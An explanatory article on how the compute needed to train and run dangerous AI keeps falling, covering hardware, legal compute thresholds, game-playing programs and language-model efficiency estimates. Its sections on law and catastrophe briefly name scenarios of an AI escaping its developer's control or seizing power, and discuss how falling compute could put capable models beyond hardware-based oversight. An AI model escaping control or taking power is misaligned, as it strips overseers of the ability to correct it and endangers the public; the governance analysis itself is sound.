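# How Little Compute Dangerous AI Could Need

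## What it means for AI to need little compute

Compute is the arithmetic that computers do to train and run artificial intelligence. People also use the word loosely for the hardware. The compute needed for an AI of a given ability has been falling for decades, which raises the question of whether a machine that anyone can buy, such as a gaming PC or even a phone, could one day train or run an AI able to kill very large numbers of people or take power.

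The amount of compute dangerous AI needs matters because many plans for controlling it rely on the machines being large. The most capable systems of 2026 are built in data centres that draw as much electricity as a city. A government can find, inspect and shut down such a site, but it can't do that with every gaming PC. Watching the large sites might be enough as long as dangerous AI needs that much compute. If it comes to need much less, either oversight has to reach ordinary computers or safety has to rely on something other than controlling hardware.

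### Training, running and holding a model

A current AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, that a program combines with an input by multiplying and adding. Researchers count this work in FLOP; one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. They measure a machine's speed in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. People often confuse the two. Even *Toward a Federal Framework*, a careful comparison of AI laws from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines FLOPs as operations "per second", though the laws it compares use the total.

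The claim that an AI needs little compute can refer to training compute, inference compute, or memory. Training compute is the total number of operations developers use once to produce the model. Inference means running the finished model, and the number of operations each answer takes determines how fast a machine must be to answer in reasonable time. Memory matters because the machine has to keep the model's parameters where it can reach them quickly. A model can need little of one of these and an impractical amount of another.

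Take a language model with 10 billion parameters that learned from 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). To process one token, the program multiplies and adds roughly once per parameter, so running costs about 2 operations per parameter, or 20 billion FLOP per token. Training costs about three times as much per token, because the program must also work backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter. The bill for training is then

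6 × 10 billion parameters × 10 trillion tokens = 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

A good gaming card sustains perhaps 10^14 FLOP/s. At that speed the training run would last about 190 years, while 10,000 data-centre chips could finish it in two days. Once trained, however, the model can run on a desktop computer. At two bytes per parameter it takes up 20 gigabytes, which fits on a card with 32. The card has to read all 20 gigabytes from its memory for every token it produces, and this limits its speed more than the arithmetic does. It still produces around 90 tokens a second, many times faster than a person reads.

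The gap is so wide because training processes 10 trillion tokens, while a user generates one token at a time. In this example, the compute used for training would be enough to generate 30 trillion tokens for users. A service with 300 million users, each drawing a thousand tokens a day, would reach that total in a hundred days. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that for widely used systems, the total compute used to run them can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

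Memory is a harder limit than speed. A slower processor delays the answer, but a machine that can't hold the model in memory has to read parameters from a disk for every token, which delays it far more. Some open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone may download) have a trillion parameters. At two bytes each, these take up two terabytes, about sixty times what the gaming card holds. Quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, shrinks that several-fold. Training needs more memory than running, because the usual methods store several extra numbers for each parameter. Training even the 10-billion-parameter model would take about 160 gigabytes, several times what the card holds, so the estimate of 190 years on one card is optimistic.

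### A ladder of hardware

The machines below span about thirteen orders of magnitude in speed. The figures are rounded, and the speeds are peak rates in the number formats AI programs commonly use on each machine. Real programs often reach less than half their machine's peak rate.

| Machine | Speed (FLOP/s) | Memory | Power draw | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller, as in a thermostat or toy | 10^8 | 0.5 megabytes | 0.1 watts | $1 |
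| High-end phone | 10^12 to 10^13 | 8 to 16 gigabytes | 5 watts | $1,000 |
| Gaming card (Nvidia RTX 5090) | 2 × 10^14 | 32 gigabytes | 575 watts | $2,000 at launch |
| Data-centre accelerator (Nvidia H100) | 10^15 | 80 gigabytes | 700 watts | about $30,000 |
| Largest clusters | 10^21 | about 100 million gigabytes | 1 billion watts | tens of billions of dollars |

The H100 dates from 2022 and its successors are a few times faster, but people still use it as a unit of computing capacity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, measures whole sites in "H100-equivalents" and projected that Colossus 2, a data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, would have 1.4 million of them in 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle slightly ahead of Colossus 2 in November, at about 1,037 megawatts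 against 946. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so any such ranking is soon out of date.

A data-centre accelerator is only five times as fast as a gaming card and has only two and a half times the memory, though it costs fifteen times as much. A data centre differs from a home computer mostly in the number of chips, but also in having fast links, which gaming cards lack, that let thousands of accelerators work together on one model.

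### Why the cost falls

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use this example to distinguish two causes of falling training costs. Computing got cheaper, as the number of operations a dollar buys on AI processors doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Algorithms also improved, so the same result took fewer operations. For image classifiers, the number of operations needed halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

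The two gains multiply. Over four years, those rates give a factor of 4 from the chips and about 40 from the algorithms, or 160 together, close to the actual 200-fold drop in price. In the notation of Pilz and colleagues, a sum of money *i* buys *b* = f_h(*i*) operations, where f_h stands for the state of the hardware. Those operations yield a performance *p* = f_a(*b*), where f_a stands for the state of the algorithms. Combining these gives *p* = f_a(f_h(*i*)), so progress in either function raises the performance that a fixed sum will buy.

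For the question of small machines, the algorithms matter more. Cheaper chips let a person buy a faster machine, but better algorithms make the machine already on the desk more capable. Researchers express this second gain as effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × (operations needed in a base year ÷ operations needed now, for the same performance).

If today's methods need a tenth of the operations that 2023 methods needed, a training run of 10^24 FLOP today has an effective compute of 10^25 FLOP in 2023 terms. The formula simplifies by treating the algorithmic gain as a single number for every task and model size. Effective compute also leaves out money, so it differs from the "compute efficiency" in the title of the paper by Pilz and colleagues, which measures performance per dollar.

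Performance in these formulas means a technical score, such as how well a model predicts the next word. A model's danger depends on what it can do in the world, and Pilz and colleagues point out that such capabilities may appear abruptly while the score improves smoothly. Even a quite accurate forecast of effective compute can therefore fail to predict when a model will become able to help build a weapon.

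An advance that lets a hobbyist match last year's best model also lets the largest laboratory build a better one with its existing budget. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz conclude that the biggest spenders will usually encounter a new dangerous capability first, and that everyone else will reach it later, after a "critical period" in which defenders can prepare. Their simple model assumes that each group's spending stays constant and that everyone gets new methods at the same time. The delay also protects people only where defenders can use a stronger AI to counter an attacker's weaker one, and Heim and Pilz doubt that they can in biotechnology.

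### What counts as catastrophic

California law sets a fairly low bar for what counts as catastrophic. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which the legislation database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

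The debate over AI that needs little compute centres on catastrophes of the same kinds but far larger, such as an engineered pandemic that kills millions, or an AI, or people using one, seizing power in a way the rest of humanity can't reverse. The difference in scale matters because an AI too weak to take over a country might still be able to kill 51 people.

### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have mostly dealt with dangerous AI by setting a threshold for training compute. Developers who exceed it must give the state reports, run tests and write safety plans, while the rest have to do little or nothing. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives these reasons for the approach: a developer can estimate training compute before a run starts, an inspector can check it afterwards, it tracks ability at least roughly, and the threshold spares universities and small firms.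 President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first such threshold, and President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office.

The EU's AI Act sets the strictest compute threshold in force. Under its *Article 51* (European Commission), regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold that it judges equally capable. Since 2 August 2026, it has had the power to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

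SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning, and keeps its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million a year. New York has copied both figures in a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). South Korea's AI Basic Act came fully into force on 22 January 2026, as MLex (2026) reported in *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned*. It also uses 10^26 FLOP, but the US International Trade Administration lists other criteria as well, including a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights.

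All of these thresholds are far beyond the reach of consumer hardware. A gaming card that sustains 10^14 FLOP/s performs about 3 × 10^21 operations in a year, so it would need about 3,000 years to reach the European threshold and 30,000 to reach the Californian one. But the thresholds count raw operations, with no adjustment for better algorithms. If algorithms for general-purpose models improved at the pace once measured for image classifiers, they would need 3,000 times less compute in a little under nine years. The card could then do in one year what takes 10^25 FLOP today, if it had enough memory, and its training run would still fall below the thresholds unless someone lowered them. Nobody knows whether algorithms can keep improving that fast.

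Lawmakers partly anticipated this. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". So far, the pressure has been to raise the threshold rather than lower it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the threshold, which was set in 2023, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. In California, the legislature included a finding in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

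Some specialised models took far less compute to train than any of the thresholds. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) note in the conference version of their paper that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, and they warn that similar biological design tools could play a part in making weapons. The gaming card could perform 10^20 operations in under two weeks. The thresholds also count only training compute, so once a developer has published a model's parameters, someone who runs them at home adds nothing to the total that the law measures.

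## Chess, Go, poker and Stratego: from supercomputers to phones

Games give the longest record of AI moving from large machines to small ones, and a program's results show fairly exactly how strong it is. Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player who is *d* points ahead of an opponent can expect to score

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, where a draw counts as half a point. A lead of 200 points is therefore worth about three points in every four games. Human ratings run from around 800 for a beginner to 2,882, the highest on record, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020).

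### Chess

In May 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It had 30 ordinary processors and 480 purpose-built chess chips, and examined about 200 million positions a second. Its strength came mostly from that speed. In 2006 the blogger at Coding Horror still thought that faster hardware and better algorithms would add little from then on. He later wrote in *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers* that he had been "completely wrong".

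Three years after his forecast, in August 2009, a phone won a strong tournament, the Copa Mercosur in Buenos Aires. Pocket Fritz 4, running on an HTC Touch HD, scored nine wins and a draw. Its performance rating was about 2,900, though that estimate is imprecise because it rests on ten games against players well below Kasparov's level. The phone examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate, so faster chips can't explain the result.

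The saving came from choosing which positions to examine. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so a program that follows every line for *n* half-moves (moves by one side) has to examine 35^n positions. An old shortcut called alpha-beta pruning avoids much of this work. Once the program finds one reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies. At best, this reduces the count to its square root, as if each turn offered only six moves. Later programs also cut short the search of moves that look poor and try the most promising moves first to find refutations sooner.

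Suppose these tricks leave the equivalent of 2.5 moves to consider per turn. In three minutes the phone could examine 3.6 million positions, enough to search about 16 half-moves ahead. Deep Blue could examine 36 billion in the same time, but at six moves per turn it would search only about 14 half-moves ahead. Real programs search some lines much further than others, so this is only an illustration.

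In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) asked how small a computer could have beaten Kasparov with modern software. A hardware overhang exists when people already own enough compute for some ability but lack the algorithms to use it, so one advance in software could suddenly make many existing machines more capable. Hippke had Stockfish 8, a free chess program, play some 10,000 matches against older programs and slowed-down copies of itself. To imitate a slower machine, he capped the number of positions the program could examine and used old benchmarks to match each cap to a real processor.

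Stockfish 8 rated about 3,400 at the full speed of a modern PC and dropped to Kasparov's level, 2,850, at 68 million instructions per second. A 100-megahertz 486, a home PC processor released in 1994, runs 70 million. With this software, a desktop computer could have matched Kasparov three years before the supercomputer beat him. The follow-up *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) reports that the program still rated around 3,000 at the speed of a good 1997 PC. Hippke estimates the overhang at two to three orders of magnitude of compute, or a little over ten years of hardware progress.

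He didn't reduce the memory, and a 1994 PC had only a few megabytes, so a real 486 would probably have done somewhat worse. His ratings also come from games between programs. But a different kind of estimate supports his result. Kaufman, who was testing the chess program Komodo, wrote in the forum thread *what is the oldest hardware when engines at GM level?* (2020) that about 15 milliseconds a move on one processor thread would make for an even match against strong grandmasters in rapid chess. Players in such games have around 25 seconds a move, so a machine more than a thousand times slower could do the same calculation in that time.

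Stockfish 8 has no neural network. Programmers wrote its rules for judging a position by hand, so Hippke's result comes entirely from search and efficient code. Neural networks improved play further. AlphaZero, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that the program won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish and lost six, though it examined 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. Its network judged positions much better than the handwritten rules did, but AlphaZero needed four TPUs, Google's own AI chips, to examine 60,000 positions a second.

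In 2020 Stockfish's developers adopted a neural network that evaluates positions more accurately and is small enough for an ordinary processor. A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can keep its search fast by adjusting the sums in the first and largest layer instead of recalculating them all. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) reports that Stockfish 14 led a rating list for fast games in July 2021, with 3,745 points at about four seconds a move on a desktop processor. By the Elo formula, the best human on record would score about one point in 145 games against it. The list compares programs only with each other, so its ratings aren't exactly comparable with human ones, but nobody doubts that Stockfish on a phone now beats every human player.

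A neural network also has to be trained, and DeepMind used thousands of TPUs for about nine hours to train AlphaZero at chess. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a similar program from scratch in two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs). The network has 6.32 million parameters, which at one byte each would take up about 6 megabytes. Its strength depends heavily on how long it searches:

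| Positions searched per move | Elo (Braun's scale) |
|---|---|
| None; the network picks a move at once | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

Braun derived the scale from matches against Stockfish 13, so these figures are also only roughly comparable with human ratings. Searching the first hundred positions adds about 800 points, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds fewer than 140, so a small machine that stops at 10,000 loses little strength.

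### Go

DeepMind's first strong Go program, AlphaGo, used 176 GPUs when it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. The version that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016 ran on 48 TPUs. By January 2017, a version on four TPUs had won 60 online games against top professionals without a loss. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, followed later that year. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that it also played on four TPUs and won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee. One of these TPUs was about as fast as an Nvidia Titan V, a graphics card that anyone could buy.

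In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute the early savings to better hardware and the later ones to better algorithms. The early AlphaGo had one network to suggest moves and another to predict the winner. DeepMind found that merging them gained about 600 Elo points and a more modern network design added over 600 more. AlphaGo Zero's network, playing its first choice every time without search, rated 3,055 on DeepMind's internal scale, close to the 3,144 of the 176-GPU program that beat Fan Hui. One pass through a network of that size takes roughly 3 × 10^10 FLOP, which a high-end phone could do in a fraction of a second.

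Training needed large amounts of compute for longer. DeepMind's main AlphaZero training run for Go took about 41 TPU-years (one TPU-year is one chip working for a year). Facebook's replication, ELF OpenGo, took about 74 GPU-years on Nvidia V100s, a data-centre chip of the time. Wu (2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*) then trained KataGo past ELF's strength in 19 days on about 27 V100s, or 1.4 GPU-years. With equal thinking time on a single V100, KataGo beat ELF in 254 of 400 games.

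The fifty-fold saving has several sources. Wu removed his improvements one at a time in two-day training runs and measured how much longer the program then took to reach the same strength. Each improvement sped up training by a factor of 1.25 to 1.65, and together these factors multiply to about 9. He suspects that the improvements have a larger effect in longer runs, and that part of the remaining gap comes from differences in engineering.

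The most valuable improvement was to have the network predict who would own each point of the board at the end of the game. The program can then learn which parts of the board it misjudged, not just that it lost, so it needs fewer games to learn as much. Wu reports that several people have used his code to reach strong amateur level on a single GPU within days.

KataGo's users went on to train versions stronger than ELF. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the training compute for the version it studied at at least 15,900 GPU-days, about thirty times what Wu's run needed. The compute used for the strongest program therefore rose again, even though reaching a fixed strength took far less than before.

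### Poker and Stratego

Poker players can't see each other's cards, so a program has to vary its play and bluff or its opponents will work out what it holds. In January 2017 Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player Texas hold'em over 120,000 hands. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University had prepared it on a supercomputer in Pittsburgh, using more than ten million core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core working for an hour). Their next program, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. Preparing it took 12,400 core-hours on one server, which would have cost about $144 to rent, and it played on two processors.

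Libratus calculated the entire rest of the hand each time it replanned. Pluribus looked only a few moves ahead and assumed that each player could then choose among several ways of continuing. This made the calculation much shorter without letting opponents exploit the program by changing their style. Six-player poker is also harder, so the roughly thousand-fold drop in compute, if anything, understates the progress.

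In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 starting hands in hold'em, and the best poker methods need more compute as the amount of hidden information grows. DeepMind's DeepNash didn't use those methods and relied almost entirely on a network trained by self-play on 1,024 TPU machines. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) report in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon and reached third place there.

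Three years later a university team built a far stronger program, Ataraxos, for less than $8,000. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained it mainly on 16 H100s for a week. In 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, it won 15, lost one and drew four. DeepNash had lost to Niemeijer at the 2023 world championship. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices, though they rely on a developer's recollection that the training took two to three months.

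Ataraxos needed about a thirtieth as many training games as DeepNash. One reason is that Sokota and colleagues let it change its play in large steps early in training while keeping it close to random play, then reduced the step size and the pull toward random play together. This kept it from cycling through the same strategies, a common problem in games of bluff, where the counter to a new strategy makes an older one work again. If the total compute saving was about 500-fold, the remaining factor of about 17 came from using less compute per game. The team wrote a simulator that runs entirely on the GPU and aimed for about 10 million moves a second.

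Ataraxos takes about 1.26 seconds a move on one H100. A shallower search takes a fifth of that time and lowers its rating by only about 50 Elo points, so a gaming card, with a fifth of the H100's speed, could play almost as well in the same time per move. Repeating the training on that card would take about 21 months, if it had enough memory.

| Game | System and year | Hardware | Operations or cost | Strength |
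|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Deep Blue, 1997 | 30 processors and 480 chess chips | 200 million positions a second | Beat the world champion |
| Chess | Pocket Fritz 4, 2009 | A phone | Under 20,000 positions a second | Performance rating of about 2,900 |
| Chess | Stockfish 8, tested 2019–20 | Speed of a 1994 home PC | 68 million instructions a second | 2,850 |
| Chess | Stockfish 14, 2021 | A desktop processor | 9.2 million positions a second | 3,745 on a list of programs |
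| Chess | Braun's program, 2026 | 8 GPUs for training | 2.5 days of training | 3,251 on its own scale |
| Go | AlphaGo, 2016 | 48 TPUs for play | Several months of training | Beat Lee Sedol |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 4 TPUs for play | 40 days of training for the strongest version | Three-day version beat the 2016 AlphaGo 100–0 |
| Go | KataGo, 2019 | 27 GPUs for training, one for play | 1.4 GPU-years of training | Stronger than ELF, which took 74 GPU-years |
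| Poker | Libratus, 2017 | A supercomputer | Over 10 million core-hours | Beat four professionals, two-player game |
| Poker | Pluribus, 2019 | One server; two processors for play | 12,400 core-hours, about $144 | Beat professionals, six-player game |
| Stratego | DeepNash, 2022 | 1,024 TPU machines for training | $3 million to $4.5 million | Third on Gravon |
| Stratego | Ataraxos, 2025 | 16 H100s for training, one for play | Under $8,000 | Beat the most successful player 15–1, with 4 draws |

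### From games to general AI

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said in 2018 that beating humans at chess, a game once thought to draw on the whole of human intelligence, takes "a brain very much smaller than an insect brain". Steven Byrnes found this plausible in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He thought a network with fewer than 50 million parameters could play superhuman chess. A honey bee has about a billion synapses, the connections between its neurons, which is about 160 times as many as Braun's network has parameters.

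Parameters measure size, though, and a program can use each one many times. Braun's network takes something like 8 × 10^8 FLOP to assess one position, so a search of 100,000 positions takes 8 × 10^13 FLOP. If each of the bee's synapses passes on a signal about once a second, its brain performs only around 10^9 operations per second. The neural program therefore performs far more operations than the bee's brain. Stockfish 8 is better evidence for Christiano's claim, since it matched Kasparov at fewer than 10^8 instructions per second.

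Christiano thinks science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better. He finds it conceivable that a mind no smarter than a crow, but designed for research, would do it better than people. The games support part of this argument, because they show that we can't reliably judge how much compute a task needs from how hard it feels to humans or from the size of the first machine that managed it. But we can't work out from this how much compute science needs, which could be as much as people expect or a thousand times less.

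Game-playing AI should be easier to shrink than general intelligence because the rules of games are fixed and a computer can simulate them perfectly. Ataraxos played 163 million games in training and learned the true result of each. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". Programming and formal mathematics partly qualify, since a computer can run code or check a proof. But no simulator can reliably predict whether a new drug will work in patients or how a government will respond to a threat, and finding out in the real world is slow.

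Many of the savings also depend on the particular game. In Go, Wu sped up training by searching most moves briefly and only a quarter of them thoroughly. Braun tried a version of this in chess but dropped it, because chess games are shorter and the extra finished games didn't make up for the lost detail. Tricks that don't carry over from one board game to another may not help much with general AI. Ataraxos is some evidence that methods can carry over, because the same methods also produced record results in the card games Hanabi and dou dizhu. For two-player Hanabi, they used a hundredth of the previous best system's compute.

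A narrow program can also be brittle. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* showed that an opponent that doesn't play Go well could still defeat KataGo by luring it into blunders. An AI acting in the world would meet far more unfamiliar situations than a Go program does, and some of its opponents would look for such weaknesses.

The early savings cannot continue indefinitely. The first program to master a game usually wastes a lot of compute, because its builders want to win and have little reason to make it efficient. Once others have removed the waste, further gains are harder to find. Hippke expected that, on a machine as slow as the 486, better software would never reduce the compute needed for chess by much more than three orders of magnitude. He also found that modern software had less of an advantage on still older PCs, which are too slow to do much with any algorithm.

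Memory may be the most important difference between these games and general AI. A chess position fits in a few dozen bytes, and a program with no stored openings can still calculate a good move from the rules. A program can't work out a language's vocabulary or a drug's side effects that way. A general AI would have to store such facts or look them up, and how much it would need to store is one of the main uncertainties in Byrnes's estimate for a gaming PC.

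## Training a language model of fixed ability for less each year

Unlike game programs, language models have no opponents to beat, so most studies of how the compute needed for training has fallen measure how well a model predicts text. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in 20 would have a loss of about 3.0.

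Algorithmic efficiency improves when later models reach the same loss with less compute. Published estimates of this improvement range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, mainly because researchers have measured different things under the same name.

### A halving every eight months

The most widely used estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known results on three standard collections of text, and started from a formula for how loss depends on size:

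*L* = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the loss that would remain even if both were unlimited. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the data. To account for progress, Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and data, increasing the effective amount of each by a fixed percentage every year. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so the two gains multiply. If better methods doubled effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

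According to the fit, the compute needed halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a 2.7-fold fall each year. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula. When they pooled the ten that predicted best, the interval widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months.

The interval is wide partly because newer models usually had both better methods and more compute, which makes it hard to separate their effects. The formula also treats all laboratories in a given year as equally skilled. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this assumption could make the growth rate up to nine times slower, and calls the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

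Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold. But Ho and colleagues found no gain of even 10,000-fold between actual models, and they warn that their results aren't compelling evidence that very small models can match much larger ones. Some new methods may do little for small models, which matters a great deal if the computer is a gaming PC.

### Gains that grow with scale

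Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small modern language model, replaced its newer parts with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer parts cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their gains also overlapped, so all the changes together gave a 7.9-fold improvement over the models of the early 2010s, rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76-fold.

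Much of the missing gain seems to come from one change of architecture, whose value depends on the size of the training run. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs, networks that read a text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. The Transformer, which replaced them, can look back at every earlier token directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted the loss above an assumed floor of 1.9 to a power of the compute *C*:

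Transformer: *L* − 1.9 = 86.2 × *C*^−0.093
LSTM: *L* − 1.9 = 39.7 × *C*^−0.067

For an LSTM to match a Transformer's loss, its compute has to grow as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093 ÷ 0.067, or about 1.39. Each time the Transformer's compute grows tenfold, the LSTM's has to grow about 24-fold, so the Transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold even without new algorithms.

In the paper's first version, from November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to about 10^23 FLOP, the size of a typical notable model in 2025. The total gain over an LSTM was 21,400-fold, but at a fixed 10^18 FLOP the gain was only 155-fold. In the current version, the curves stop at 2023, with runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, where the gain is 3,360-fold.

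These large numbers all come from extending the curves four or five orders of magnitude past the experiments, which ended around 10^18 FLOP. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25% larger or smaller, the 3,360-fold gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The small-scale figures are closer to what Gundlach and colleagues measured.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, converts the first version's figures into rates. Spread over 2017 to 2025, the 21,400-fold gain at large scale means that the compute needed halved about every 7 months, close to the rate that Ho and colleagues found. The 155-fold gain at fixed scale means a halving every 13 months. Even that may be too fast, because Epoch AI puts the large-scale gain at 2.23-fold a year, which implies that it built up over about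 twelve years. Over that period, the 155-fold gain would mean a halving only about every 20 months.

The switch from LSTMs to Transformers also accounts for most of the gain at small scale, and it can't be repeated. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of increasingly large Transformers, all built the same way. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

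### Catching up with a known model

The 60-fold figure comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Scher asks how much less compute developers need to reach an ability once someone has shown that it is possible. He calls this catch-up progress and separates it from how fast better methods improve the best models.

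Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests in areas such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge. For each score on the index, he listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a trend line through them. The training compute needed for a given score fell 57-fold each year by a weighted average of the slopes, and 16-fold by the median. His overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

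Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show the kind of change he was measuring. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and did better on most tests. At that pace, training compute would fall 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so it produces many more tokens and costs more to use, and some of the compute saved in training is used at inference instead.

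The lines rest on few models, sometimes only two or three, and their slopes range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest begins with Grok 3, which xAI had trained with a great deal of compute. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score on the index with far less. The gap arose because xAI had used more compute than it needed, not because anyone had made a tenfold discovery in that week. One critic wrote under Scher's full post that such results were "screaming" that the method was unreliable. Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and another suspect model and still got 44-fold, with the median unchanged at 16-fold. The critic expected the compute needed for one high score to fall about 13-fold in the following year.

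Test scores can also rise faster than ability, because developers train for the tests. Epoch AI calculates a slower rate of gain, 2-fold to 5-fold a year, from a comparison over a longer period. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 had five years earlier, but it does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ho's best guess, counting all stages of training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold, though he says his answer might change from day to day.

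### What the gains consist of

Apart from the Transformer, the largest change that Gundlach and colleagues identified was a corrected calculation of how to divide compute between model size and training data. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into size. Given ten times the compute, a developer following their rule would make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times the data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that both should grow about equally, by a factor of 3.2 each, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at the training sizes of 2023. It saved very little in the small runs that Kaplan's team had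 studied, which helps explain why the team missed it.

For small models, better training text seems to matter more than better model designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of published designs and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. The oldest collection contained pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest drew on the whole web, and its makers had trained a separate program to select text that improves a model. At 10^19 FLOP, the better text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, they cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year, which halves it every 18 months.

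Patel and Han published this rate in September 2026, and of the measured rates it comes closest to the conditions on a gaming card. A card working at 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s would finish one of their largest runs in three days. However, they tested only easy questions and left out AI-written text and training by trial and error, which have driven much of the recent progress. They also suspect that careful data selection helps small models most because, unlike large models, they have no capacity to spare for low-quality data.

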